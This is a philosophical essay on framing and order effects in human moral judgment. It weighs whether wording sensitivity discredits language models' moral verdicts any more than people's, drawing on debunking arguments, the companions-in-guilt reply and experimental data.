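# Framing effects in human and language-model moral judgment, and whether they discredit both alike

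## What does it mean to debunk a moral judgment, and what is the companions-in-guilt reply?

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a case is presented rather than by anything morally relevant about it. Psychologists have studied these effects in people for decades, and researchers now look for them in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The effects matter to philosophers because a judgment that varies with phrasing seems to depend on the wrong thing. Some critics conclude that the moral judgments of language models deserve no trust. The companions-in-guilt reply is that the same reasoning would discredit human moral judgment, which hardly anyone is willing to give up.

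The standard example of a framing effect is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to combat it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option, Program A. Another group of 155 read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

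The certain option is the same in both versions, because saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead. The gamble is also the same in both, and it too saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by arguing that the wording determines whether readers think of the outcome as a gain or a loss. On their account, each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each further death likewise adds a little less harm, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. People also give moderate probabilities less weight than they should, which strengthens both tendencies.

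The disease problem shows a wording effect, which is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts, or asking the same question, in different words. An order effect is a change caused by the sequence in which cases or answer options appear. There would be an order effect here if more students favored Program A when it was listed first, or if their answers depended on which other dilemma they had just read. Surface sensitivity is the tendency of a judge, human or model, to show framing effects of any kind. Tversky and Kahneman used a between-subjects design, in which different people saw different versions, so their results did not show any individual student giving contradictory answers. A within-subject design can show this because each person answers every version.

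The disease problem is limited as evidence about morality because Tversky and Kahneman asked which program the students would favor, and a student could favor one program while thinking it morally acceptable to adopt either. For this reason, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, excluded studies that asked only for a choice or a preference. The distinction is not sharp, since the paper did count a medical decision on behalf of someone else as a moral judgment. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) gives a clearer example, taken from the psychologists Petrinovich and O'Neill. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side-track where it will kill one person. People agree more readily with pulling the lever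 when it is described as saving the five than when it is described as killing the one, although they all know that five will live and one will die.

There is also a dispute about whether such pairs of descriptions are equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and would then have a reason to prefer the certain option in that version only. If so, readers' answers differ because they understood the facts differently, which is not a framing effect as defined above. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and hold that giving different answers to truly equivalent descriptions still counts against the judge.

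### How a language model comes to give a moral judgment

A language model is a large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it using example answers and ratings of its own answers by people or other AI systems. To obtain a moral judgment, a researcher gives the model a written case with a question and records either its reply or the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". Many systems choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on two occasions, and an experimenter has to separate this variation from the effect of rewording.

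Here, "judgment" can mean the verdict in the answer, whether or not a model believes anything. The practical question is then whether someone who reads the verdict has reason to rely on it.

### Two ways to debunk

To make a debunking argument is to argue that a judgment deserves no trust because the process that produced it does not track whether it is true. Kahane (2011) describes the general pattern in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes something. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Kahane's more realistic case is a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite.

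Kahane adds two limits on debunking arguments. They cannot show that a belief is false, since a belief formed by tossing a coin can still be true. And an irrelevant influence somewhere in a belief's history is not enough to debunk it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief in a way that rules out any contribution from truth-tracking processes.

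Most of the philosophical literature on debunking starts from the origin of moral judgments. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has deeply shaped what people value, such as their concern for their own children and their readiness to return favors. Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist has to say how truths about value relate to natural selection. If there is no relation, people could arrive at those truths only by a fluke, like a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets wind and tides steer the boat. If the realist says instead that selection favored ancestors who could grasp moral truths, Street thinks this is poor science. A simpler explanation is that caring for one's children led to more surviving descendants, whether or not it was true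 that one ought to care for them. She concludes that realism is mistaken and that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

The philosopher Richard Joyce applies a similar argument to moral beliefs. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes Joyce's best-known illustration, in which a man discovers that someone once slipped him a pill that causes the belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The man should no longer be confident of his belief until he has checked it, although the discovery does not show that Napoleon won. Joyce thinks that learning about the evolution of morality puts moral beliefs in the same position.

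Street writes that any causal influence on people's values, not only evolution, could support this form of argument if it meets two conditions. The influence must be extensive enough to put most of the judgments in doubt, and there must be a better explanation of the judgments than that the influence tracked the truth. The training of a language model is an obvious candidate. A critic can say that training rewards a model for predicting what people write and for producing answers that raters like, and that neither is the same as being right. The first condition looks easy to meet, since training shapes everything a model says. The second is harder, because human writing may contain a good deal of moral knowledge, in which case training could track moral truth indirectly. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, objects to the common opinion that Street's argument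 can do without its evolutionary details, and maintains that its success depends on empirical claims about where moral judgments came from. If he is right, a critic of models cannot simply borrow her conclusion, and needs an account of what training actually rewards.

A different kind of debunking argument relies on measured sensitivity to irrelevant features and doesn't require a history of how the judge came to be. People make this kind of argument when they cite framing effects against models. According to McDonald and colleagues, if a way of forming judgments gives contrary verdicts under two equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. A judge who does this often enough is unreliable, meaning they don't tend to judge correctly. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has made this kind of argument against human moral intuitions.

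A judgment can be vulnerable to one of these two kinds of argument but not the other. The man who took the Napoleon pill would give the same answer however anyone phrased the question, so he would pass a test for framing effects even though his belief has an unreliable source. Consistency across wordings therefore doesn't prove reliability. Conversely, a witness with excellent eyesight and a good view of an accident has a sound basis for estimating a car's speed, but might still give a different estimate depending on whether the lawyer says "hit" or "smashed into".

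They also face different objections. Sinclair replies to origin arguments with an example in which an observer condemns an act of torture because it causes unwanted agony. Evolution may explain why humans react this way without any mention of moral truth. But if causing unwanted agony is what makes the act wrong, the observer's judgment responds to a morally relevant fact. This reply does not work for framing effects, where the verdict changes even though the agony, the number of deaths and every other morally relevant fact stay the same. The weak point of the sensitivity argument is how much the wording affects people's judgments. In the disease problem it did not determine everyone's answer, since 28% of the students who read about lives saved still chose the gamble, and 22% of those who read about deaths chose the certain option.

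### Companions in guilt

The phrase "companions in guilt" comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie defended an error theory of morality: people who make moral judgments are trying to state facts, but there are no moral facts, so the judgments are systematically mistaken. He said his opponents' best move was to look for companions in guilt, meaning another area of thought that the critic of morality also relies on and to which the same complaints apply.

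Cowie and Rowland, in the *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, give a deliberately simple example. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so widely and stubbornly about morality. The reply is that people also disagree about the age of the earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and some religious believers at about 6,000, yet nobody infers that the earth has no age. Disagreement alone therefore cannot show that there are no moral facts. They divide this kind of reply into two claims. The companionship claim is that the original argument also applies to the other area, and the costliness claim is that its conclusion there would be unacceptable.

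Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) contains the most developed version in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether any are true. The companion is what philosophers call epistemic facts: facts about what a person is justified in believing, or what counts as a good reason to believe it. James Lenman, who reviewed *The Normative Web* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lays out the core argument in five steps:

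1. There can be epistemic facts only if there are moral facts too.
2. Some epistemic facts do exist.
3. It follows that there are moral facts.
4. The existence of moral facts would make realism about morality correct.
5. Realism about morality is therefore correct.

Cuneo supports step 1 by arguing that requirements on belief share the features that make moral facts look suspicious to their critics. Moral requirements, for instance, are supposed to bind people whatever they want, and they fit awkwardly into a scientific picture of the world. Step 2 is persuasive because it is odd to deny. If there are no facts about good reasons for belief, then there is no good reason to believe the error theory either. Lenman is not convinced by the companionship claim. He suggests that when people call smoke a reason to believe in a fire, they may mean only that smoke makes fire more probable, which is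 an ordinary descriptive fact with nothing suspicious about it.

Philosophers have used the same argument against debunking. According to Selim Berker's seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response to Street is that if her argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to abandon.

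Hallvard Lillehammer's book *Companions in Guilt* (2007) separates arguments by analogy from arguments by entailment. An argument by analogy points to a troubling feature that morality shares with its companion. For example, someone might argue that people disagree about beauty as much as about right and wrong. An argument by entailment rests on the claim that one area depends on the other, for example that science would be impossible unless some moral judgments were true. Lillehammer's later chapter, also called *Companions in guilt*, adds arguments by absorption, which treat morality as part of another, more respectable area.

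Cowie and Rowland point out that any successful argument of this kind shows that something is wrong with the skeptic's argument, but not which premise is false, and offers no positive account of the area it defends. It can also backfire, because someone who finds the skeptical argument compelling may accept that it applies equally to both areas and conclude that it discredits both.

### The argument against models and the reply

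The sensitivity argument against language models can take this form:

1. If a judge's moral verdicts often change with features of presentation that make no moral difference, then that judge's way of forming moral judgments is unreliable.
2. The moral verdicts of language models often change with such features.
3. So language models' way of forming moral judgments is unreliable.
4. If a judge's way of forming moral judgments is unreliable, nobody should trust its moral judgments without independent confirmation.
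5. So nobody should trust the moral judgments of language models without independent confirmation.

The companions-in-guilt reply keeps premises 1 and 4 and applies them to people:

6. People's moral verdicts also often change with features of presentation that make no moral difference.
7. So, by premises 1 and 4, nobody should trust people's moral judgments without independent confirmation.
8. But conclusion 7 is false: people may trust many of their moral judgments without such confirmation.
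9. So premise 1 or premise 4 is false, and the argument fails to establish its conclusion about models.

Premise 6 is the companionship claim and premise 8 is the costliness claim. The reply is an argument by analogy in Lillehammer's sense. Mackie's opponents usually defend morality by comparing it with another subject, such as mathematics or the theory of knowledge, whereas this reply compares two kinds of moral judge, humans and language models. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that this argument has not established that models judge badly, not that they judge well.

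Experiments can test premises 2 and 6. Premises 1, 2 and 6 all contain the word "often", and the reply works only if the word has the same threshold in all three. If models change their verdicts much more than people do, a critic could set the threshold between the two rates, which would make premise 2 true and premise 6 false.

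## When does a framing effect show that a judgment is unreliable?

Whether the sensitivity argument works depends on how often a judge's verdicts have to change with presentation before the judge counts as unreliable. Philosophers have mostly debated this threshold for human moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people form immediately, without working them out from other beliefs. Much of the debate concerns an argument in Sinnott-Armstrong's *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008). His target was moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. An intuitionist can hold, for example, that people are justified in believing it wrong to torture a child even if they cannot give an argument for it. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument has five steps:

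1. If people form moral intuitions in conditions that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified unless people can confirm them by inference from other beliefs.
2. Wherever moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
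5. So in those circumstances people's moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.

This conclusion allows moral beliefs to be justified if people can support them with reasoning. It threatens intuitionism, and Sinnott-Armstrong extends it from the intuitions psychologists have tested to moral intuitions in general. He declines to say exactly how much error is too much, but he thinks it obvious that a process is unreliable if it goes wrong at least half the time, and that a belief is not justified if the believer should give it a 45% chance of being false.

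### How likely is the frame to decide the verdict?

Demaree-Cotton grants Sinnott-Armstrong's standard of justification but objects to the claim that any intuition subject to framing effects is unreliable. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, but hardly anyone concludes that beliefs based on it are unjustified. Likewise, a framing effect might be real but change very few verdicts. She argues that reliability depends on how likely the frame is to determine the judgment, meaning that the person would have reached an incompatible verdict if only the frame had changed. On her amended version of the argument, intuitions are unreliable only where this is likely enough, and a critic has to show that it is likely enough in many circumstances. She points out that Sinnott-Armstrong calls the probability of error large without estimating it.

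Demaree-Cotton estimates the share of people whose judgment the frame determines by taking the percentage who make a judgment under one frame and subtracting the percentage who make it under the other. One of her examples comes from an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996). In it, a man named Nick is selling a Mazda from a year in which a third of the cars had a serious defect, and he lies to the buyer about the car's year. Participants rated how immoral the lie was when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the judgment of 22% of participants and that the other 78% would have judged the same way in either order.

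She repeated this subtraction for every suitable experiment she knew of, leaving out studies that asked people what they would choose or prefer, such as those using the disease problem. Across the statistically significant effects, an average of 79.8% of judgments would have stayed the same, with individual results ranging from 60% to 96%. Including the comparisons with no significant effect would have raised the average.

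Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% reliability is enough for an intuition to be justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it, though she admits she has no strong sense of where the threshold lies. Her figure is far above the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong regards as plainly inadequate. She also suspects that the experiments exaggerate the problem because they use bizarre dilemmas about which few people have firm views. Outside morality, psychologists have found that framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes, as many do about abortion, or when the matter concerns them personally. She expects the same of everyday moral questions but acknowledges that nobody had yet confirmed it.

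Only four of her thirty significant results fell below 70%, and she has doubts about all four. Three came from a single experiment with 25 people in each condition. The fourth came from replacing a character's name with "you", which she thinks may change the morally relevant facts.

She concedes that a judgment made outside a laboratory may be exposed to several frames at once. If three features of presentation each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did would be 49%. She knew of no research on whether frames combine in this way, and McDonald and colleagues still regarded the question as open in 2021.

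### What group percentages reveal about individuals

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to treating the difference between two groups as the chance that a randomly chosen person would have judged differently under the other frame. Some people may switch in the opposite direction from the majority, and these switches cancel out in the totals.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the group percentages leave open. Let p be the share of people who approve of an action under one frame and q the share who approve under the other. Let a be the share who would approve under both. Then p − a would approve only under the first frame and q − a only under the second, so the switching rate is

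(p − a) + (q − a) = p + q − 2a.

A between-subjects experiment measures p and q but not the overlap, a. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of p and q, so the lowest possible switching rate is |p − q|. The overlap must also be at least zero and at least p + q − 1, since two groups that together exceed 100% of people must share some members. The highest possible switching rate is therefore the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

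In the disease problem, 72% chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 22% when they read about deaths. The switching rate could be anything from 50% to 94%:

| What a person would choose | Fewest possible switches | Most possible switches |
|---|---|---|
| The certain option under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| The certain option only when reading about lives saved | 50% | 72% |
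| The certain option only when reading about deaths | 0% | 22% |
| The gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |
| Switching rate | 50% | 94% |

Both columns would produce the percentages that Tversky and Kahneman reported. Demaree-Cotton's method yields the 50% because she assumes that nobody switches against the general trend. In the Mazda experiment, her figure of 22% is also the minimum share of people who switch, and the maximum is 46%. Her average of 80% of judgments unchanged is therefore the most favorable reading of her data.

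How much this matters depends on whether many people switch against the trend. That seems unlikely for some wordings, since it is hard to see why saying that pulling a lever kills one person would make anyone more willing to pull it. Order effects are less predictable. After condemning someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, one participant might also condemn pulling a lever, to be consistent, while another might notice the contrast and find the lever acceptable.

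Switches in opposite directions can also hide a framing effect completely. Demaree-Cotton describes judgments about pushing the man off the bridge as immune to order effects, citing, among others, an experiment in which 46% found the push acceptable in one order and 48% in the other. Those figures are compatible with any switching rate from 2% to 94%. A rate near 94% would be very surprising, but the experiment could not rule it out.

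The percentages also do not show how switching is distributed across people. As Demaree-Cotton notes, a rate of 20% could mean that everyone's judgment depends on the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people's judgments depend on it every time. In the second case, those people would have much more reason to distrust themselves.

Researchers have to show both versions to the same people to settle these questions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that between-subjects experiments alone cannot accurately measure the extent of moral framing effects. They tested four kinds of framing effect with a within-subject design and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

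### From switching to error

We cannot calculate the error rate from the switching rate alone, even if we know the switching rate exactly. Suppose that two versions of a case are morally equivalent, that people encounter them equally often, and that exactly one answer is right. Anyone who switches is right under one version and wrong under the other, so switchers are wrong half the time. People who do not switch may be right both times or wrong both times. The overall error rate is therefore at least half the switching rate.

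For the disease problem, a switching rate of at least 50% guarantees an error rate of at least 25%. This assumes that the choice between the programs has a right answer, which is a simplification, since Tversky and Kahneman asked only which program people favored.

If the same answer is right for everyone, the error rate in this example is much higher than 25%. If the gamble is right, 72% of people were wrong under one wording and 22% under the other, an average of 47%. If the certain option is right, the average is 53%. Much of this error could come from disagreement between people that would exist without any framing effect. The 25% figure is a weaker result but harder to avoid, because it holds even if the right answer varies from person to person, provided that it does not vary with the wording.

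The same reasoning limits what framing effects can prove. If everyone switched, the guaranteed error rate would still be only 50%. As *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow, 2016) points out, evidence of framing alone cannot show that people's answers to yes–no moral questions are wrong more often than right. To guarantee the 45% error rate that Sinnott-Armstrong mentions, the switching rate would have to be 90%. Demaree-Cotton's average switching rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 10%.

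Her 80% is therefore not quite comparable with Sinnott-Armstrong's 55%, because the first figure measures consistency and the second measures correctness. Andow warns against confusing the two. Treating every switch as an error overstates the damage that framing does, and counting only switches understates people's total error because it leaves out cases where they are wrong under both frames.

A switching rate of zero would remove only one reason to distrust a judge and would not prove the judge correct, as the Napoleon pill example illustrates.

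Deciding how much guaranteed error to accept is partly a moral question. McDonald and colleagues argue that a level of unreliability that would be harmless in a trivial matter may be unacceptable when a mistake could break up families or friendships. An earlier commentary, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), maintains that framing effects would be a problem for moral judgments even if the low estimates of their size were correct. Demaree-Cotton allows that moral beliefs might have to meet a higher standard because they are so important, but replies that Sinnott-Armstrong would then have to argue for that standard, which he has avoided doing. A single threshold for "often" in the sensitivity argument is therefore unlikely to suit every use of a moral judgment. For example, a guaranteed error rate of 10% may be alarming in someone allocating ventilators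 even if it is tolerable in someone discussing a hypothetical trolley.

### Separating the frame from ordinary inconsistency

People sometimes answer the same question differently on two occasions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured this with six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. The 288 participants, nearly all British, rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should sacrifice the one person, then rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later. The dilemmas came in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed.

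On average, 14% of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. The figure was 8% for the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient to obtain organs for five others, and 20% for the case of a bystander who could divert poisonous gas from a room of five workers to a room with one. About another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint.

Some of these people might have thought it over and changed their minds for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for evidence of this by questioning participants a third time and found little. People who had reversed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse it again. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion. Such self-reports are not very dependable, and some of the reversals may reflect careless answers rather than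 real changes of view.

People sometimes give different verdicts when asked about the same dilemma twice, which complicates any within-subject test of framing. Suppose researchers show people two wordings of a dilemma a week apart and 20% give opposite verdicts. If 14% would have done so with the same wording both times, most of the apparent framing effect is ordinary inconsistency. Subtracting leaves 6%, which is slightly too low because chance changes will sometimes cancel a change that the wording would have caused. If the two influences are independent and chance is equally likely to reverse either verdict, the wording alone would make about 8% switch.

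A researcher who compares one person's answers under two frames can count switches that the frame did not cause, because people sometimes change their answers at random. Between-subjects experiments largely avoid this problem, since random changes do not create a systematic difference between large groups, but they can miss switches that cancel out. Language models' answers can also vary at random, so a researcher has to put the identical question to the same model repeatedly before attributing a change of verdict to the wording.

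This correction isolates the frame's effect, but repeat disagreement still counts against the judge's reliability. Two opposite verdicts on the same case cannot both be right, whatever caused the change, so repeat disagreement of 14% implies an error rate of at least 7%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accordingly treat this disagreement as evidence of unreliability in its own right.

A person can also have a high switching rate with no repeat disagreement. Someone might approve of pulling the lever whenever a description emphasizes the five lives saved, disapprove whenever it emphasizes the one person killed, and give the same pair of answers every week. The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that framing effects may reflect this sort of conflict between stable intuitions. At least one of the intuitions is still mistaken, but a person who notices a stable conflict can reason about which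 one to give up, which is harder for someone whose answers vary at random.

### Effects on the strength of an intuition

Counting only how often a frame reverses people's verdicts leaves out smaller changes. In Andow's example, survey respondents rate their agreement with a moral claim from 1 to 6. If the average answer is 1.2 under one frame and 2.5 under another, people tend to reject the claim under both frames, but much less firmly under the second.

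He argues that such changes matter because moral reasoning involves weighing intuitions against each other. Suppose John and Jane both think that it is wrong to claim welfare benefits without being legally entitled to them, and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and only mildly about the second, while Jane feels the reverse. They would give the same answers to yes–no questions about these two views, but would probably design very different welfare systems. If a frame can shift the strength of John's intuitions to match Jane's, it can change his eventual position without reversing either intuition.

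Andow's evidence for this is less clear than his argument. In one experiment he cites, by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), participants judged whether a man named Karl should open a trapdoor to save people from a trolley. According to Demaree-Cotton's table, 52% said he should not in one order and 80% in the other, so at least 28% of verdicts depended on the order. The average answers on a six-point scale, 3.24 and 2.12 respectively, conceal this because both fall on the same side of the midpoint, as if only the strength of the judgments had changed. To show an effect on strength alone, researchers would have to look at people whose verdicts stayed the same.

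Andow suggests that philosophers could protect themselves from framing effects by relying on which answer an intuition favors and ignoring how strong it feels. He doubts this would be easy, since people often weigh their intuitions without being aware of it. Ignoring strength would also leave them little basis for choosing in a dilemma, where they feel pulled in both directions.

Some intuitionists have responded to framing effects by defending a more modest class of intuitions. Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, they hold that people know by intuition that certain facts count for or against an action, and must then work out what to do overall. Andow later tested judgments of this kind and found that framing had little or no effect on them. In one of his experiments, however, only 72% of participants agreed that an innocent bystander's death counts against pushing him in front of a trolley.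 Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some participants thought they were being asked whether pushing was wrong overall. When he took steps to prevent that reading, agreement rose to about 90%, roughly the share who correctly answered a simple logic question.

These results help Ross's kind of intuitionism but are less useful to anyone who needs a verdict. Almost everyone can agree that one death counts against an action and five rescues count in its favor. The dilemma is which consideration outweighs the other, and Andow argues that framing can affect this comparison.

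### When the presentation is relevant

Everything so far assumes that the two versions are morally equivalent. McDonald and colleagues cite several researchers, including Sher and McKenzie (2006), who question this for well-known framing experiments. A speaker's choice between two accurate descriptions can convey information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears the phrase can infer that it probably was. Similarly, an official who announces that a program will save 200 people, rather than that 400 will die, may seem to be recommending it.

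A reader who takes that hint may still be reasoning well. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so the hint is misleading in their studies, but participants cannot know this. Outside the laboratory, it might be sensible to assume that a knowledgeable speaker chose the words for a reason. The bound on error would then not apply, because the right answer might differ between the two descriptions.

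McDonald and colleagues reply that someone would have to establish this separately for each experiment. That seems correct, but before critics of moral judgment count a switch as evidence of error, they also need a reason to think that the wording gave people no relevant information.

A similar dispute concerns experiments that change who performs the action. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, presented the effect of such a change as further support for Sinnott-Armstrong. In a trolley case, 90% of participants thought it permissible to kill one person to save five when the case was about a man named John, compared with 65% when it was about "you". In another experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table, a gunman's captives will die unless the main character shoots one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 53% thought "Jim" was obligated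 to shoot, and 19% thought "you" were.

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the agent's identity is morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know much about themselves that they do not know about Jim. They may expect to be traumatized by the killing, or doubt that they could carry it out, which could affect what they ought to do. Her explanation is more convincing for the shooting than for the trolley case. A person's likely trauma might well cancel an obligation to kill, but it is less obvious why it would make pulling a lever impermissible. It is unclear from the percentages alone whether participants were responding to facts of this kind or holding themselves to a different standard.

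The order of cases can also be informative, because thinking about one case may draw attention to a consideration that bears on the next. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the usual argument from order effects depends on an ambiguous principle. On one reading, there is good evidence that intuitions are sensitive to order, but the principle that such sensitivity makes them unreliable is false. On the other, the evidence is weak, and the principle would also discredit memory, perception, testimony and careful deliberation, which are all sensitive to order in the same sense.

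Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, describe a dilemma for anyone who uses influences such as framing to discredit a large class of moral beliefs. Either the influence is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it does not make them unjustified. A small framing effect would not be a main basis for the beliefs, and a large one that arises because the wording is informative would not make them unjustified. The dilemma is a useful warning, but it does not rule out large effects caused by uninformative wording. Only experiments can settle whether such effects are common.

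Demaree-Cotton has since moved further from the critics. In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, she rejects the test she used in 2016, on which a judgment is suspect if an irrelevant factor would have changed it. She imagines that an experimenter makes her angry before she reads about a possible injustice. The anger makes the case seem important, so she thinks carefully about who is suffering and why, and concludes that the main character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had made her cheerful instead, she would have daydreamed and absent-mindedly judged the act permissible. Her belief depends on an irrelevant mood, but she thinks it is justified because she formed it by careful reasoning. On this view, a critic has to show that framing leads people to use a defective way of forming beliefs, and even a very large effect would not be enough by itself.

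The example does show that discovering that a good judgment might easily have been different does not always discredit it. But people who rely on another judge's verdict, whether the judge is a person or a language model, usually cannot tell whether it came from the careful process or the careless one. If the two moods are equally common and produce opposite verdicts on the same facts, half of those verdicts are wrong.

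## How much do wording and order change people's moral judgments?

McDonald and colleagues provide the broadest estimate of how much wording matters. They began with 3,613 articles and kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Every experiment tested what psychologists call valence framing, comparing a positive description of a moral problem, such as one that mentions the lives an option would save, with a negative one, such as one that mentions the deaths. Both versions had to have the same expected outcome, so an experiment that changed the number of people at risk between versions did not qualify.

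McDonald and colleagues expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The pooled d for the between-subjects experiments was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57.

This is easier to interpret as a difference in percentages. Suppose that people vary in how strongly they favor an option, that their attitudes follow a bell curve, and that they approve of the option if their attitude is above a certain point. Changing the frame shifts the whole curve by d standard deviations. If the two groups end up equally far from an even split, the difference between the shares who approve is

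Φ(d/2) − Φ(−d/2),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its middle. With d = 0.50, about 60% approve under one frame and 40% under the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap is smaller when most people agree. For example, the same shift would reduce approval from 90% to 78%.

The true effect is probably smaller than 0.50. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find large effects, which makes the average of published results too high. This bias is easiest to see in small experiments. Their results vary more by chance, so without this bias they should fall well below the average about as often as well above it. McDonald and colleagues found very few small experiments with small effects, and a cluster of results right at the threshold for statistical significance. They suspect that journals rejected weaker results,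 or that researchers adjusted their analyses, perhaps without realizing it, until they reached that threshold.

To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many results are missing and adds them until the pattern is symmetrical. It added 93 results and reduced d to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28), a gap of about 9 percentage points around an even split. The correction is uncertain because it assumes that missing results are the only reason the pattern is lopsided. If small experiments found larger effects for some other reason, such as more striking scenarios, 0.22 would be too low.

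The guaranteed error rate is half the gap, which makes it 10% before the correction and between 4% and 5% after it.

Both averages depend heavily on the disease problem. Although McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments that asked only for a preference, 116 of their 243 between-subjects results came from the original version of that problem, which asks readers which program they would favor. Another 91 came from versions that, for instance, changed the number of lives at stake or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. Only 36 came from unrelated scenarios.

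The original disease problem had a pooled d of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for all other scenarios. Since altered versions of it averaged 0.53, the unrelated scenarios must have averaged less than 0.46. Their average would be about 0.28 if every result counted equally, before any correction for publication bias. This estimate is rough because the statistical model did not weight results equally, but it suggests that the disease problem is unusually sensitive to valence framing and that the overall average overstates the effect on other moral judgments.

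Even the disease problem now looks less sensitive to framing than it first did. By the same conversion, the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman reported corresponds to a d of about 1.4, more than twice the pooled figure for that problem.

McDonald and colleagues also looked for circumstances that make the effect larger or smaller. Scenarios that put human lives at risk had a d of 0.51 and other scenarios 0.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So could the difference between students (0.52) and other people (0.46). Online and in-person experiments gave almost identical results. The researchers could not compare men and women because many articles did not report how many of each took part.

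These comparisons leave most of the variation unexplained. McDonald and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If so, the true effect is close to zero in some experiments and 1 or more in others, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect on any particular moral question.

### Order effects in the trolley cases

Research on order effects relies heavily on two trolley cases that philosophers devised. In Switch, someone can divert a trolley away from five people onto a side-track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People are much more likely to approve of diverting the trolley than of pushing the man.

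People's approval of diverting the trolley depends on which cases they have just read. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) presented several sets of dilemmas in opposite orders. One set combined the trolley dilemma with two others in which a healthy person is killed to save five patients, either by scanning his brain or by removing his organs. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that dilemma came first and 1.5 when it came last.

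Petrinovich and O'Neill did not count this as an order effect. They reported one only for a set made up entirely of trolley cases, and no major effect for the other two sets. The comparison above comes from *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012), which reanalyzed the data one dilemma at a time. Testing many dilemmas separately makes a chance finding more likely, but other experiments show the same pattern.

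Wiegmann and colleagues summarize a study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) in which 94% of participants found it acceptable to divert the trolley when Switch came first, compared with 78% when Footbridge came first. The share who found it acceptable to push the man was nearly the same in both orders.

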